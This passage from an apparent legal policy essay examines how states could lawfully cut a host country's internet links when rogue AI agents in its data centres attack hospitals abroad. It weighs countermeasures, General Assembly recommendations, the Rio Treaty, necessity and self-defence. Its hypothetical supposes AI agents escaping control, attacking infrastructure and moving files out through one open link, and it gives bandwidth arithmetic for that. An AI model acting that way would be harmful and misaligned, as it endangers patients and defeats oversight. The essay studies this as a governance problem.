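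A cut-off would also affect countries that had done nothing wrong. The ILC's commentary discusses a nearly identical case, in which an injured state suspends transit rights as a countermeasure. According to the commentary, other states that suffer as a result cannot complain unless they have rights of their own in the matter. A neighbour that used the route would therefore have a claim only if it had such a right, for example under a treaty guaranteeing its traffic.

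Countermeasures might also justify some operations inside the host state, such as changing router settings without causing damage. *Offensive Cyber Operations as Relief for Citizens Under Internet Blackout* (Genkin, 2025) makes a similar argument for restoring access. It urges states to consider disabling the equipment that Iran uses to block its citizens' internet access, and argues that such operations can be precise, temporary and reversible. The argument is weaker for a cut-off, because disconnecting people restricts the rights that Genkin's operations would restore. Genkin also notes that a targeted government would struggle to identify who was responsible, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with countermeasures, which must follow a demand and are meant to persuade the target to comply.

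### States that the agents have not harmed

Suppose the agents attack hospitals in two countries, while the host state's cables land in five others. The 2001 articles give the right to take countermeasures to "injured" states, roughly those to which the host owed the duty individually or which the breach specially affected. The two victims would qualify. The other five could suspend service under ITU rules, but if a treaty barred one of them from doing so, that state would need a right to take countermeasures on behalf of others.

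States have disputed for decades whether a state that was not itself injured may take countermeasures. A 2000 draft of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility included that right, but governments objected that it would bypass the Security Council and destabilize treaty relations. The Commission then left the question open in Article 54. It had found only a handful of examples. In one, the United States and other Western countries suspended the Polish airline's landing rights in 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, without following the procedures in their aviation treaties.

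The EU's ban on Belarusian airlines is a more recent example. On 23 May 2021, Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight that was travelling from Greece to Lithuania, and arrested the journalist Roman Protasevich and his partner, who were on board. The EU closed its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines on 4 June. Talmon (2023), in *Banning Belarusian Airlines in Response to Belarus’ Diversion of Ryanair Flight FR4978*, argues that the ban breached aviation agreements and that the diversion injured only Poland, because the aircraft was registered there. Yet in the Security Council only Russia and China criticized the ban, and few governments supported Belarus's complaint at the UN's aviation agency. Talmon concludes that states treated the ban as a lawful countermeasure by third parties.

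Hofer is more sceptical of this kind of evidence. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law permits or requires it, and governments that impose sanctions usually describe them as foreign policy. In court, they tend to rely on treaty exceptions. Most of the practice also comes from a small group of mostly Western states. Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Italy and Costa Rica have openly supported a right to third-party countermeasures, but France has rejected such a right for cyber operations.

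Hofer's caution seems right, since states can tolerate one flight ban without accepting a general right to break treaties. Chatham House also considers the question unsettled, although it sees more practice now than in 2001. The argument for third-party countermeasures may not extend to rogue agents. It applies to duties owed to all states, such as the prohibitions of aggression and genocide, or to all parties to a treaty that protects a common interest, whereas a host state's failure to control its data centres may breach only a duty owed to the countries that the agents attacked. The five cable states would have a stronger legal case if they gave the two victims money, intelligence or software for the victims' own countermeasures. Chatham House considers such help permissible within limits.

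### What the General Assembly can recommend

The UN General Assembly must now hold a debate within ten working days of a veto, but it can respond sooner. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request the session, according to United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024).

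The Assembly may then recommend "collective measures", which could include suspending telecommunications. It came fairly close in 1982, when it called on states to sever diplomatic, trade and cultural relations with Israel after an American veto blocked sanctions over the annexation of the Golan Heights. Many governments kept their relations with Israel anyway. United Nations University finds that the Assembly recommended far-reaching sanctions until 1980 and has been much more reluctant since.

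The Assembly cannot turn a recommendation into an order, because the Charter does not give it that power and it could not give itself that power by resolution. UN members promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Assembly's recommendations on peace and security. Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, adds that the Assembly can usually recommend collective measures after a veto without using the 1950 resolution. In practice, the resolution is therefore useful mainly because it lets the Assembly meet quickly and has a well-known name.

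The most recent new session followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Two days after Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council voted to call the session, with eleven members in favour, Russia against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2623*). Russia could not veto this decision because it was procedural (Congressional Research Service, *United Nations Security Council and General Assembly Responses to the Russian Invasion*). It was the Council's first such referral since 1982.

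On 2 March, 141 states voted for an Assembly resolution that deplored the aggression and demanded a Russian withdrawal. It did not recommend sanctions, and Hofer points out that only a minority of UN members imposed any. Support fell over time. A resolution on the war received 107 votes in February 2026, with 12 against and 51 abstentions, according to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026).

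A recommendation could still help states organize a cut-off by giving them a common start time, list of exemptions and review date. Ministers would also find it easier to defend a suspension at home if a hundred states had asked for it. But Article 103 of the Charter would not give a recommendation priority over trade agreements, and a recommendation would not activate national laws that depend on a Council decision.

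### The Rio Treaty and regional sanctions

The Rio Treaty, a regional mutual defence pact that the United States and most Latin American countries signed in 1947, mentions communications almost as explicitly as Article 41 does. Under its Article 8, members may agree to partly or completely interrupt economic relations and "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and radiotelephonic or radiotelegraphic communications". Article 6 allows them to respond to any situation that might endanger the peace of the Americas, which is broad enough to include rogue agents.

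Members can adopt these measures by a two-thirds vote, and none has a veto. Under Article 20, the decision binds all members, except that none has to use force without its consent. Within the region, the treaty thus provides much of what a Council order would, although several countries, including Mexico, have since left it.

The legal doubt comes from Article 53 of the UN Charter, which prohibits regional "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorization. Governments argued about this in 1960, after agents of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo helped organize a bomb attack that injured Venezuela's president. That August, the members of the Organization of American States agreed to break diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and interrupt some trade, beginning with arms.

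The Soviet Union asked the Security Council to approve these sanctions on Trujillo's government because doing so would imply that regional sanctions needed the Council's approval, and Moscow could then veto any against Cuba. The United States answered that "enforcement action" meant force, and that a group of states did not need authorization for steps that each could lawfully take alone. Together with Argentina and Ecuador, it proposed that the Council merely "take note" of the sanctions. The Council agreed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

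The vote did not settle the question, but later practice has mostly followed the American view. After a coup in Niger in 2023, for example, the West African bloc ECOWAS froze trade and utility services with the country without the Council's authorization, and Nigeria stopped supplying it with electricity.

The American argument is persuasive for suspensions under the ITU constitution, since each member already has the right to suspend. It is less persuasive if a regional body tells its members to break other obligations. Only a host state that belongs to the body has accepted its rules in advance. A host state elsewhere could reasonably ask what authority a group of American or African states had over it.

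### Necessity

Of these defences, only necessity could excuse an unlawful operation against a host state that had done nothing wrong and had not consented. Article 25 of the ILC's articles, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), allows it only if the act is "the only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.

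The standard example of necessity is from 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began leaking oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The Tallinn Manual accepts that necessity can also apply to cyber operations.

Suppose agents in three data centres are about to disable hospitals abroad, and the host government cannot reach the buildings because rebels control the area. Most states have closed their links to the country, but one has refused. A state whose hospitals are in danger might be able to justify breaking into the routers that serve the data centres and blocking their traffic. It would have trouble justifying this if it could protect its hospitals by disconnecting them from the internet for a day, since the intrusion would no longer be the only way to protect them.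 Disabling the whole country's gateways would almost certainly fail the second test, because it would endanger the host state's own hospitals.

A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. This could matter a great deal if the agents came from one of its own laboratories. A private company's mistake is not automatically attributed to its government, but a government that ran the project, or knew of the danger and let it continue, could lose the defence. Even a successful plea may still leave the state owing compensation, and necessity cannot excuse an act of aggression.

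### Self-defence

A state that wanted to destroy the host state's routers or cut its cables by force would need to rely on self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter permits after an "armed attack". An operation by agents that killed many people might qualify as one, judged by its scale and effects. If the host government directed it, the victim could respond much as it would to a missile attack, but it would have to use only necessary and proportionate force and report to the Council immediately. Other states could join in only if the victim asked them to.

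If the agents were not acting on anyone's behalf, the argument would be much weaker. The United States and some other governments claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and the United States relied on this claim in Syria in 2014. Many states reject it, and the ICJ has never endorsed it. A state that extended the doctrine to software would be treating a program as the perpetrator of an armed attack, and using force on the territory of a government that might itself be a victim.

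Self-defence would also rarely justify isolating a whole country by force, because attacking the three data centres would usually be a more limited way to stop the agents.

### One open link

Except for binding decisions of regional bodies, all these legal bases allow states to act but don't require them to. A government that keeps its links to the host state open generally breaks no rule, so other states have no wrongful act to justify countermeasures against it. They could argue that by knowingly carrying the agents' attacks, the government was allowing its territory to be used against them. The government could respond by blocking the attacks they reported and carrying all other traffic.

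States have sometimes defied even binding regional decisions. In 1964, the Rio Treaty's members decided to break diplomatic relations with Cuba and stop most trade. Mexico refused. It kept its embassy in Havana, allowed flights to continue, and faced no serious penalty.

One open border may not be enough for aircraft to reach their destinations. Talmon notes that Belarus's national airline stopped flying to Germany even before the EU's ban took effect, because every neighbour except Russia had closed its airspace. But data that left through one open neighbour could continue to almost anywhere. If other countries closed 98% of a host state's 10 terabits per second of international links, the remaining 200 gigabits per second could carry a one-terabyte set of files in 40 seconds. Agents that obtained only a hundredth of that remaining capacity would need a little over an hour.

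The other governments could respond by suspending service with the holdout, which the ITU constitution also allows. The threat might persuade a small country to close its links. But if the holdout were the permanent member that had vetoed the Council order, the other governments would have to disconnect one of the world's largest economies to isolate the host state.
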